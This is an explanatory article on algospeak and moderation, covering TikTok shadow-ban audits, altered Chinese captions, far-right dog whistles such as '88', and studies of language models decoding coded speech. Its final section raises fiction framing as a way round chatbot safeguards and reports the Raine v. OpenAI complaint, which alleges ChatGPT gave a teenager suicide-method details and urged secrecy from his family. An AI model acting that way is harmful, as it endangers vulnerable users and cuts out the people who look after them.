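Users test for suspected shadow bans by watching their view counts. In a shadow ban, a platform reduces the reach of someone's posts without telling them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites an American survey in which a drop in engagement was the most common sign people used to diagnose one.

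For most of April 2026, the researchers recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts, a total of 556,946 observations. They had sorted the accounts beforehand by the side each took on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or American immigration enforcement, and they compared the sides by views per 1,000 followers.

In the pooled hourly observations, the accounts critical of Trump and those supporting the Palestinians appeared to reach fewer people. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two sides did not really differ, was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

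That number is almost meaningless, because the observations are not independent. A video with 10,000 views at noon will have about 10,000 at one o'clock, so the later reading adds very little information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of readings per video, and ρ measures how closely readings of the same video resemble each other (1 means identical). The videos on the three topics had about 184 readings each, and ρ was 0.98, so the design effect was about 180. Dividing the 173,050 readings by 180 gives the equivalent of about 960 independent readings, or roughly one per video. The videos in the main comparison came from only 57 accounts, and Ibrahim and Girmay had assigned sides by account.

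When each account was represented by a single figure, the gap disappeared. Ibrahim and Girmay measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random account from one side has greater reach than a random account from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Delta runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither side has an advantage. It was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine.

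They also shuffled the accounts between the sides at random 3,000 times, which removes any real difference. The pooled method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, while the account-level method did so 4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Anyone who pools readings this way is therefore almost certain to find evidence of a shadow ban, even if there is none.

The audit rules out only fairly large effects. The margins of error reach a delta of about 0.5 on both topics. The audit could therefore have missed suppression at a delta of 0.4, where accounts on the favoured side would come out ahead in 70 pairs out of 100. Immigration enforcement had only 11 accounts, too few to support any conclusion. Nor does the new result show that TikTok is free of political bias in general, since Ibrahim and other colleagues had earlier reported that its recommendations favoured Republican-aligned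 content during the 2024 election.

The comparison also cannot show whether TikTok penalises words, because both sides of an argument use mostly the same words. If the software halved the audience of every video that mentioned Gaza, both sides would be affected equally and the measured difference between them would still be near zero.

On 22 January 2026, a group led by American investors took over TikTok's US business. Users soon accused TikTok of suppressing videos about Epstein, ICE, and Alex Pretti and Renee Good, whose fatal shootings had led to protests. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) compared public posts containing these names with posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". Both groups of posts fell to almost zero on 25 January and then recovered, which matched an outage that TikTok had reported during a severe winter storm.

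Researchers analyzed more than 100,000 TikTok videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). People could still post the plain words "ice" and "epstein" in public, and those posts still got views, which is evidence against a blanket ban on either word. The analysis could not detect a small number of removals or a modest cut in reach. It also did not cover the words "kill" and "suicide", or private messages, where some users said TikTok had blocked "epstein". TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the researchers, replied that outsiders cannot verify such a statement.

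The only test that varied the words themselves was small and is several years old. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, a campaigning group called Accelerate Change had TikTok creators post ten pairs of videos about voting. In one version, the creator said words such as "voting" and "midterms"; in the other, the creator held them up on handwritten signs. Tubefilter's *Is TikTok suppressing views on voting-related videos?* reported that the spoken versions got 65% fewer views. The group's president concluded that TikTok was suppressing voting videos and had cut tens of billions of views.

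Ten pairs of videos are too few to support that conclusion. All the videos together had about 370,000 views. If the 65% refers to totals, the versions with signs had about 274,000 and the spoken ones about 96,000, so a single viral video could account for most of the difference. TikTok objected that creators had posted on different days and at different times, and that one had deleted a spoken version after it reached 15,000 views. Someone silently holding up signs may also be more interesting to watch, much as the "music festival" was more interesting than a protest. The basic design was still right, and with several hundred pairs, random posting times and the same presentation in both versions, it could settle whether the word "suicide" reduces a video's audience. TikTok could easily run such a test, and outsiders could too, given enough time.

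### Wrongful removals and appeals

In one documented mistake in the spring of 2026, TikTok removed a video in which the British fact-checker Full Fact gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), TikTok said its automated systems had identified the video as violent and criminal behaviour. It rejected Full Fact's appeal and lifted the penalty on the account only after staff completed a quiz about the guidelines. After Full Fact published its complaint in April, TikTok restored the video and called the removal a moderation error.

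Full Fact suspected that keywords or themes had triggered the removal. That is possible, but something in the images could also have triggered it. The software misclassified advice about a war as promotion of violence, but the case doesn't show that a different word would have prevented the removal.

Mistakes like this are a small share of TikTok's removals. From April to June 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million of more than 42.2 billion videos worldwide, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations. TikTok restored around 6.3 million videos after successful appeals, about 3.3% of the number removed. In the previous quarter, it restored 8.8 million out of 184 million, or 4.8%, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026).

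TikTok (2026) has presented a similar figure, under 5% for the last quarter of 2025, as evidence of its accuracy. But a restoration rate is closer to a minimum for mistakes than an estimate of them. It leaves out wrongful removals that users did not appeal and those where TikTok wrongly rejected the appeal, as it first did with Full Fact. If only a third of wrongful removals led to a successful appeal, the true share would be about 10%. The fall from 4.8% to 3.3% could mean fewer mistakes, fewer appeals or stricter handling of appeals. Meta's precision estimates are more informative because they do not depend on users appealing.

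Full Fact probably misread TikTok's proactive rate when it wrote that TikTok claims to remove 99.3% of violating content. The rate was 99.5% in the spring of 2026 and, like Facebook's, covers only content the company removed.

These numbers don't cover videos that stay up but reach fewer people, which is what many users of "unalive" fear, but they help explain that fear. TikTok restored 6.3 million videos in three months, so almost any community on the platform will have members who had a harmless video removed, and some of those videos will have contained a word that looks like the cause.

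### What the substitutes cost

A code word fails when someone takes it literally. In January 2023, TikTok users were using "mascara" to mean sex or a sexual partner, and one man used it in a post about being sexually assaulted. The actress Julia Fox thought he was talking about make-up and commented that she didn't feel bad for him. She apologised when people explained what he meant.

The meaning of "unalive" is easier to guess, and the word has moved into ordinary speech. *No More Killing—Only Unaliving* (2025), an article in the school newspaper The Shield, reports that pupils regularly use it to refer to death. The technology writer Anil Dash has heard people say aloud that someone "unalived himself", and he points out in *We are going to kill "unalive"* (2026) that no algorithm monitors those conversations. He adds that older people usually don't know what the word means, which could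 matter if a pupil in trouble says it to a teacher.

Dash supports content warnings and abbreviations such as "SA", and accepts that people sometimes want distance from a painful subject. His best argument against "unalive" is that it gets past the filters people set up for themselves. Someone who has lost a relative to suicide may set an app to hide posts containing the word "suicide". That filter is a simple harm classifier she runs for her own protection, but a post that says "unalive" will still reach her, even if its writer only meant to avoid TikTok's software.

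Other parts of Dash's case are weaker. He writes that billionaires now decide which words people may say, but concedes that the ban may exist only in users' minds. He also worries that AI tools trained on self-censored posts will have little information about genocide. But these tools are also trained on books and news reports, which use the word freely, and language models can already interpret a good deal of algospeak.

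His remedy is for people to say what they mean, which he admits may take courage. But each creator has a reason to wait for others to go first. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that "suicide" would halve a video's audience. Avoiding the word then preserves 2.5% of the views on average and has almost no downside for the creator, but it hurts viewers whose filters no longer work. A creator who always avoids the word also never finds out whether using it would have reduced the audience.

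## Altered captions in Chinese film-recap videos

Interviews with TikTok creators recorded their beliefs about moderation but couldn't show how often those beliefs change what people write. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, counted altered words in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The creators narrate and caption these videos, and some captions replace Chinese characters with Latin letters even though the narrator says the ordinary word. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, the caption for "elf" (*jingling*) keeps the first character and replaces the second with an "L".

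Altered captions could fool only software that reads them and ignores the sound, because a system that transcribed the narration would find the ordinary word.

### How Zhao counted the alterations

Zhao was mainly interested in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but used YouTube because its videos are easier to collect. Zhao searched YouTube for the Chinese term for film recaps and kept 96 channels with at least 1,000 videos each. Of these, 73 also operated on Douyin under the same name, usually with a much larger following. Because the captions are part of the video image, Zhao used software that reads text from video frames.

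Zhao then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to flag suspicious mixtures of letters and characters and suggest the original words. Zhao checked every suggestion, using the full caption or the video where necessary, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. A term qualified if it kept at least one Chinese character, contained at least three letters, or spelled out the whole pronunciation. These rules favour precision over recall, and Zhao gives no estimate of how many alterations they miss.

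The dictionary leaves out emoji, words that creators split or skipped, and substitutes such as "Uncle Hat" for the police. It also leaves out two-letter abbreviations such as "ZF" for "government" (*zhengfu*), which La Prensa Latina's *Chinese social networks crack down on tricks used to circumvent censorship* gives as an example of how people avoid politically sensitive words. The dictionary may also include a few terms unrelated to evasion. Zhao's training examples for GPT-4o include "w" for *wan* (ten thousand), which is everyday shorthand in informal Chinese, like "k" for a thousand in English.

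The choice of videos probably raises the figures. Zhao picked film recaps because they have a lot of captions and violence, so pet or comedy videos would presumably contain fewer alterations. Creators who repost on YouTube may also differ from those who stay on Douyin.

### Which words creators altered

About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only about 15% of the videos contained an alteration. In roughly 9% of videos, which is most of those with any alterations, creators altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

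Zhao grouped the words by topic and calculated each topic's alteration rate, the percentage of times its words appeared in altered form.

| Topic | Altered appearances | All appearances | Alteration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 377,658 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 110,434 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 173,365 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 560,386 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 263,939 | 3.2% |
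| Sex | 1,586 | 59,855 | 2.6% |
| "First", "most" and similar words | 10,082 | 564,183 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 243,490 | 1.1% |

Across all 15 topics, creators altered about 90,000 of the 3.3 million appearances of the dictionary's words, or 2.7%. The dictionary contains only words that somebody altered at least once, so the rate for creators' whole vocabulary would be lower.

Even words about killing appeared unaltered about 94% of the time. Assuming the Douyin copies had the same captions, this fits poorly with a strict ban on those words. It fits better with a fear of losing some viewers, which a creator might act on in one video and forget in the next. That fear seems widely shared, since in every topic except ghosts, medicine and luxury, more than three-quarters of the channels altered words.

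### Two commercial word checkers

Chinese creators can run a script through a commercial checker, which flags words that might get a video into trouble. Zhao changed the altered words back to their original form, drew a random 5% of the caption text, and used two of these tools, Cizhua and Check51, to check it for use on Douyin.

Creators had altered 171 words in this sample, and at least one of the two tools flagged 61 of them (36%). Cizhua also flagged 947 words that creators had not altered, and Check51 flagged 3,116 such words. Even if Check51 had flagged all 61 altered words, they would have made up less than 2% of its flags.

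The disagreement is probably smaller for common words. Five percent of 90,000 alterations would be about 4,500, so the figure of 171 looks like a count of different words, in which a rare word counts as much as "murder". Zhao also lists the 20 words that creators altered most often. For all of them except "corpse", at least one tool gave a reason for caution, though sometimes the reason was for a similar word.

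The two tools often gave different reasons for flagging the same word. Cizhua flagged "suicide" as violent language, while Check51 flagged it as superstition and pseudo-science. Both classified "death" as a medical term that could cause trouble in an advertisement. As Zhao notes, the companies that sell these tools have a reason to warn too much, because a customer who loses a video over a word that the tool passed will blame the tool.

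### Why a narrator would avoid "first"

Creators altered "first", "most" and similar words more often than words for weapons or the police, though they also used them far more. A platform has no obvious reason to object to a phrase like "the first victim". Zhao traces these alterations to China's advertising law, which prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". The authorities have penalised many online merchants under it, and platforms have written the prohibition into their own rules.

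The law is aimed at sellers who boast about a product, and the word "first" serves as a sign of such boasting. Film plots usually involve no product. Cizhua's explanation includes the caveat that phrases such as "first day" are not superlatives, while Check51 only warns against exaggeration. About a third of Check51's warnings, including its warning for "murder", cited the advertising law or earlier penalties.

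Zhao didn't interview any creators, so the link to the law is an inference from the choice of words and the tools' warnings. The inference is convincing because people have no other obvious reason to be nervous about the word "first".

### What Douyin says it restricts

Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, said that the restrictions applied only to e-commerce, not to ordinary users. Li said that claims that people need code words, such as "rice" for money, "are just rumors being spread around", and blamed unofficial guides to Douyin, whose lists of sensitive words people believe without question.

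A dispute from July 2022 suggests how such rumours can start. According to China Media Project's *Don't You Dare Say WeChat* (2022), the writer Li Shanglong complained that Douyin had interrupted his live streams with eight violation notices in one day. He said he had to replace "making money" with "making rice" and "pandemic" with "facemasks", and couldn't even say "live-stream studio" or "country".

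Douyin replied that many of these claims were false. Hosts could mention WeChat, a rival company's app, but Douyin issued a safety warning if they invited viewers to make purchases there. They could advertise a "limited-time offer" if it met Douyin's standards for such offers. Douyin did require standard expressions for the pandemic, to stop hosts from exploiting sympathy to sell things. It said it had never made anyone use code words.

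Both sides could be right if Douyin's software treated "WeChat" or "limited-time offer" as a sign of a suspicious sale. That doesn't explain "country", and Douyin's reply, as China Media Project summarises it, didn't address that word.

Many users did not believe Douyin. One pointed out that a video may still lose viewers for using an allowed word. Similar confusion arose in 2024. *China's TikTok Denies It'll Restrict Content on Current Affairs, Finance, and Healthcare* (Yicai, 2024) reported that Douyin would stop supplying advertisements to accounts covering those subjects but would not restrict what they published.

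The three accounts of what Douyin forbids are incompatible. Douyin describes a narrow set of rules, mostly about selling. The checkers flag thousands of words, and creators avoid a smaller set, most of which the checkers don't flag. Zhao concludes that creators' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms actually moderate. The study can't establish this comparison, because it has no data on which videos Douyin removed or demoted. Creators would also have altered their captions if they had guessed Douyin's rules correctly.

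There is little in the three accounts about a written rule that recaps seem quite likely to break. In December 2021, a Chinese industry association listed 100 kinds of content that short videos must not include. According to Gizmodo, one was clips of television shows used without authorisation. The films in Zhao's sample often had no licence for distribution in China. If the rule extends to film clips, many recaps would violate it regardless of how their creators wrote "murder" in the captions.

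### Videos with advertisements

Some creators interrupt the story to promote a sponsor's product. They altered fewer words in these videos, although Zhao had expected them to alter more because they had more money at stake.

Zhao compared 142,036 videos from 70 channels that could be matched to Douyin accounts, using a regression that gave each channel its own baseline and adjusted for caption length, followers and likes. Videos with an embedded advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than similar videos without one. For the 189 words that creators altered most often, the rate was 3.11 points lower in videos with an advertisement. Zhao calls the second figure an increase in one sentence, but the coefficient in the paper's table is negative. The standard errors were 0.37 and 0.74, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. Followers and likes made no clear difference,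 though 70 channels are too few to rule one out.

Zhao also compared the sponsored videos with others that the same channels posted on the same day. The alteration rate for poison and drugs was 2.6% in the sponsored videos and 5.4% in the others, and for police it was 1.3% and 3.3%. The rate for "first", "most" and similar words was higher in the sponsored videos, at 3.0% compared with 2.2%. Zhao suggests that creators became more careful about the words that platforms and the law explicitly warn advertisers about.

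The sponsored captions include the sales pitch as well as the plot, and Zhao didn't separate the two. If the extra alterations were in the pitch, some creators may have been disguising the kind of boast that the advertising law prohibits, while an altered "first" in the plot would not disguise such a boast. The difference is also small, and only 498 videos had advertisements, so it may not appear in a larger sample.

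Zhao has no explanation for the lower rates on other topics. Perhaps sponsors check these videos before they are published and dislike captions full of stray letters. Whatever the reason, creators didn't change their general habits, since Zhao found no significant change in a channel's alteration rate after its first advertisement.

### Older censorship and the campaign against obscure wording

Chinese internet users were evading keyword filters before Douyin existed. Platforms in China have long blocked political expression by keyword, and users have responded with puns and abbreviations. Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* describes one of the best known, an imaginary animal whose name sounds like an obscene insult. People used the same methods for worse purposes. La Prensa Latina reported that potentially fraudulent promotions disguised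 words such as "loan" and "credit card".

Political terms are rare in Zhao's dictionary, which contains hardly any variants of President Xi Jinping's name. Zhao suspects that creators avoid such subjects because the penalties could be severe. Creators also have little reason to mention Xi when recapping films. A count of altered words leaves out people who avoid a subject entirely, so it is least informative about the subjects people are most afraid to discuss.

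The authorities eventually acted against the code words themselves. In July 2022 the social network Weibo said it would clean up "misspelled" words that spread harmful information and improve its keyword-recognition software. *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) reports that China's internet regulator and education ministry announced a national campaign against irregular language on 11 October 2024. It targeted distortions of the sound, form or meaning of words, as well as vulgar slang and "ambiguous expressions". The campaign focuses on prominent places such as trending lists and homepages, according to the Chinese notice reproduced in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*.

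The campaign made altered wording an offence in its own right. Software that looked for odd spellings would detect this offence well, but it would treat a disguised loan advertisement and a misspelling of the word "elf" the same. According to China Digital Times, many Chinese users objected that censors and platforms had created the code words in the first place.

Zhao found no abrupt change in monthly alteration rates, but the data stop at the end of 2024, less than three months after the announcement. Most of the recaps also probably never reached a trending list.

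In December 2025 the regulator went further and issued a list of 13 kinds of conduct prohibited for online influencers. China Daily reported that the list includes "deliberately misusing language". A revised language law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires web series, online films and games to use standard Chinese as their basic language, according to China Daily's *Legislation revised on spoken, written Chinese usage* (2025). Under the text in Wei (2025), *Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language (Revision)*, authorities order violators to correct the violation, then warn or publicly criticise those who refuse. The law covers "online audiovisual programmes" but doesn't mention short videos by individual users, so it is unclear whether a film recap with a few Latin letters in its captions would break it.

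## Coded hate and misinformation read by language models

A creator who disguises the word "murder" in a film recap is usually posting harmless content, but other people write in code to spread hatred or lies. Language models can now decode a lot of altered wording, so a platform might hope that a better model would help its classifiers detect this conduct again.

### Far-right codes under a TikTok video

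In January 2025 the Daily Mail posted a TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration, where Musk made a gesture that some viewers took for a Nazi salute. By 26 January the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe (2025) sorted comments by hand and described their findings in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism.

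Some commenters praised Musk in ordinary slang. Others used dog whistles, expressions with an innocent meaning for most people and a second meaning for insiders. The best known is the number 88, which stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. One commenter claimed to have watched the video 88 times. TikTok's rules prohibit the code words and symbols that hate groups use to avoid appearing hateful, so this comment falls under the harm category, but a classifier that took it literally would let it through.

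According to Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, the codes help people avoid removal and mark them as members of a group. Some commenters taught others to use the codes correctly.

Commenters in this thread may have used codes more to signal membership than to evade moderation, because the researchers also found "Heil Hitler" written out in full. But the researchers could only see comments that were still up. TikTok may have removed most of the plain comments and few of the coded ones, in which case the codes worked very well at evading removal. The researchers chose one video for its popularity and don't say how many comments contained codes, so their account can't show how common the practice is.

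Even specialists have to guess at some meanings. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe suggest that a "23" beside a DNA emoji might refer to the superiority of the white race, since W is the 23rd letter of the alphabet. The racist reading is plausible under that video, but it would be absurd under a biology lesson, because humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes.

Worldcrunch, a news site, reports that two researchers found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts spreading far-right dog whistles in three days. Extremists often use such codes to say things that might otherwise lead to prosecution, and better moderation software would not remove that reason.

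### What disguise costs the writer

Someone who uses coded language to spread a falsehood among strangers may not be understood, because strangers, unlike insiders, haven't learned the code. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) describe this as a trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. As a writer alters more words, software detects the message less often, but fewer readers understand it.

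They model understanding with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, such as the number of words replaced, and U(d) is the share of readers who recover the meaning. Half of readers recover it when d equals β, and α sets how steeply the share falls around that point. For example, if β is 3 and α is 1.5, 82% of readers understand a message with two altered words, 50% understand one with three, and 18% understand one with four.

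Fillies and colleagues call the point where fewer than half of readers can follow the message the "Majority Understandable Modulation". They calculate it for individual texts and average the results. Detection has a similar curve with its own halfway point, and the paper somewhat confusingly uses the same name for both.

To test the model, they wrote 20 short falsehoods about COVID-19, such as the claim that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen. A researcher altered each sentence in seven ways, including abbreviations, emojis and code words. Each kind of alteration had five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence, which made 700 items in all. Seven language models then judged whether the sentences contained misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to reconstruct the altered words. A reconstruction counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

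For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, understanding fell below half at about 0.85 code words and detection at about 2.7. The 0.85 figure comes from a fitted curve and reflects the model's ability to reconstruct the word in only 40% of cases after a single substitution. With two words replaced, the curve implies that the model still flagged about three-quarters of the sentences. Another table in the paper puts the detection figure at 3.7, but with either figure, the model lost the meaning of the message before it stopped flagging it. For code words, understanding fell below half before detection did in all seven models.

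This would be good news if it held for people, because readers would stop understanding disguised misinformation before the software stopped detecting it. But the test used language models in place of human readers and required them to supply the exact missing word. A person can often get the gist of a sentence without knowing that word. The models also saw each sentence alone, while someone on TikTok can use the video, the other comments and the writer's earlier posts to work out the meaning.

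The detection results have a different weakness. All 700 items were falsehoods, so a model that answered "misinformation" every time would have scored perfectly. When GPT-4o-mini flagged a sentence whose words it couldn't reconstruct, it may have been reacting to the words that remained, such as "mask" and "brain". Fillies and colleagues would have needed to test true sentences about masks, altered in the same ways, to find out whether the model was detecting falsehoods or just strange remarks about COVID-19.

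Some of the models were also small or old. The understanding thresholds for two of the models, from Mistral and Qwen, match to four decimal places for five of the seven kinds of alteration, so those two sets of thresholds may not be independent evidence.

The researchers made up the code words for the experiment, which is the biggest difference from real algospeak. People who write "unalive" lose very few readers because their audience already knows the word. Fillies and colleagues allow for this in their model, where shared background moves the curve to the right.

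In an invented example, β is 1 for strangers, 4 for insiders and 2.7 for the detector, and α is 1.5 for all three. A message with three code words would be clear to about 5% of strangers and 82% of insiders, and the detector would flag it about 39% of the time. The trade-off therefore seriously hinders people trying to spread misinformation widely, but hinders extremists talking among themselves much less. If insiders teach newcomers in public, as they did under the Musk video, the strangers' curve also shifts, and the detector's might too if the company notices.

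### How well models keep up with new wording

In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4 could decode 69 of the 70 terms compiled for the interviews with TikTok creators. Given only the term, it got 79.4% right. Among its errors, it mistook "le dollar bean" for the Lebanese pound. When they retried the missed terms with an example sentence, the total rose to 98.5%.

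The test was fairly easy. Each prompt described the kind of alteration to expect, and Fillies and Paschke had refined the prompts on the same terms they tested. The press had also explained many of these terms in 2022, so the answers may have been in GPT-4's training data. Fillies and Paschke acknowledge that GPT-4 might do worse on newer expressions.

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, tested newer expressions. Mehta, who was about to enter ninth grade, recruited 24 friends to help collect 100 phrases used by children born since 2010. Many were ambiguous. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage or mock someone. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'* reported how often people in each group understood the phrases, saw how context changed their meaning, and recognised a safety risk.

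| | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 did about as well as the parents. The children had an advantage because the phrases came from their generation. Much bullying uses words that any adult understands, so 404 Media goes too far in suggesting that a parent might recognise only a third of the bullying a child receives. But the moderators' scores are worrying because classifiers trained on moderators' labels will tend to miss the same insults.

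Dog whistles can mislead both language models and people. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a French one in which the name of a European nationality refers sarcastically to people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini mistook a message containing it for a remark about prices. According to the paper, a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

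*IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, summarises earlier work in which Mendelsohn and colleagues asked a model for the hidden meanings of dog whistles from a glossary of 300. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle was.

More recent models do reasonably well at detecting coded posts. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts from between October 2025 and May 2026. The models' accuracy was about 79 to 82%, and it rose to 83 or 84% when they were given a description of 11 ways people disguise meaning. Conventional classifiers trained on labelled posts were about 68% accurate.

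Those scores would look worse on an ordinary feed, where far fewer posts are coded than the roughly 45% in the sample. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4, at its best, caught about 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If only 2% of posts were coded, then in every 10,000 it would catch about 154 of the 200 coded posts and wrongly flag about 950 others, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The false-alarm rate on an ordinary feed would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with suspicious-looking words.

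The models were also screening for coded language rather than harm, and Firoozfar and colleagues warn against treating coded language as proof of harm. Sometimes the hidden meaning is trivial. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) takes its title from a disguised complaint about food. It tested five models on coded Chinese online reviews, and none was best at both catching the coded reviews and not flagging the others.

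### Disagreement about uncoded hate speech

Moderation systems often disagree about what to do with a sentence even when its meaning is plain, so decoding coded language is not enough. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million sentences, none of which used coded language, through seven systems. They built the sentences from templates that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. Some of the hateful sentences also called for harm.

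Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for the moderation service of the French company Mistral. The systems disagree less than these averages suggest, because they use different scales. OpenAI's moderation service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.40, while Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63.

The positive sentences are better evidence, because the scores fell on opposite sides of those thresholds. Mistral's service scored positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. When a sentence called people "great" but used a racial slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically scored it between 0.86 and 1, and OpenAI's service between 0.02 and 0.14.

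It is not obvious which system was wrong, because praising Klansmen doesn't directly insult a protected group, and a platform might deal with it under a separate rule about hateful organisations. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see what each would classify as hate speech by default. Newer models may classify it differently. Still, a platform that changed suppliers could end up with a different rule about slurs without anyone deciding to change it.

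### Classifiers that take a written policy

A platform can make that decision itself with a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy. If extremists adopt a new number as a greeting, staff can add a rule to the policy that the number is hateful when people use it as a salute but not when it is a price, an age or a year of birth. The model can then apply the rule to the next post.

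The model also outputs its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so staff can check which part of the policy it relied on. But it processes only text, so it would miss the Hitler profile photos that some commenters under the Musk video used.

Someone still has to discover the code and explain it. In *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, small open models could judge whether a post used a term in its slang sense when the prompt contained that term's definition. They had more trouble when the prompt contained a whole forum's glossary, apparently because they handled long inputs poorly and didn't reliably follow output instructions. A hate speech policy that listed every known code could cause the same problem. Larger models would do better, but the researchers chose small ones to keep down the cost of processing about 100 million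 posts, and a big platform has far more posts than that.

A platform can rewrite a policy quickly, but deciding what it should cover takes longer. A classifier can apply a rule about 88, but the platform has to decide how to treat a historian who explains the code, someone who posts a screenshot to report abuse, or a user born in 1988 who puts the number in a username.

### Other people who use the same words

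As with "sewer slide", software that learns a code may flag people who use it harmlessly. For example, the granddaughter of a Holocaust survivor might warn other parents that 88 in a username may be a salute to Hitler. Software that treated 88 as an ordinary number would pass her post, but once it recognised the code, it might flag the post as hateful. It might also flag Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe's article, which spells out dozens of far-right references.

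Her post mentions the code without using it to salute anyone. Gligorić and colleagues found in 2024 that language software that can't make this distinction censors counter-speech, which answers or criticises hatred. They also found that teaching the software the distinction helps.

Reclaimed slurs are harder because the speaker does use the word. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group have adopted to express pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three such slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% were reclaimed uses.

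Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 and did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. WildGuard, a classifier designed mainly for chatbot conversations, flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed way.

Part of the gap is due to the design of the comparison. The labels came from a question that told annotators to suppose the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't give the models this information. A classifier working from text alone usually lacks this information too. The models were also fairly old and did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

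ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, takes a written policy and returns the probability that a post violates it. In one part of their study, Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory posts. They conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing between the two.

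That is slightly harsh, since the probability fell twice as far for the reclaimed posts. But the apparent improvement in accuracy is misleading. ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Calling every post reclaimed would have scored about 0.74, because most of them were. The exception made ShieldGemma less likely to silence the community but more likely to miss an attack on it.

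Giving the classifier information about the speaker could help, but it could also introduce bias. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that markers of a speaker's ethnicity could reverse a model's judgement about whether a text was hateful, and that reversals were more common for some ethnicities than others. A reversal may be correct when the text contains a reclaimed slur, but for most sentences it would mean that the platform held people to different standards because of their ethnicity. Larger models changed their judgements less often, which reduces the bias but could also make them less responsive when the speaker's identity matters.

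Chance and Chang suggest sending such cases to human reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, across several languages, about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that an AI model scored highest. Reviewers would therefore have to read about 32,000 tweets in every million to find half of the hateful ones, and a tweet in a code that the model didn't recognise would probably rank too low for them to see.

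The study also simulated how much exposure to hateful tweets platforms could prevent with the moderators they reported employing and the best publicly available models. On average across six languages, they prevented about a quarter of it. The moderators made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated.

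## Chatbot requests presented as fiction

Being able to decode "88" doesn't help a language model judge a request presented as fiction, because the request contains no code. Someone can ask a chatbot in plain words for a scene in which a character dies by suicide, and the chatbot can't check whether the scene is really for a novel.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their lawyers allege in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to help him write a suicide note.

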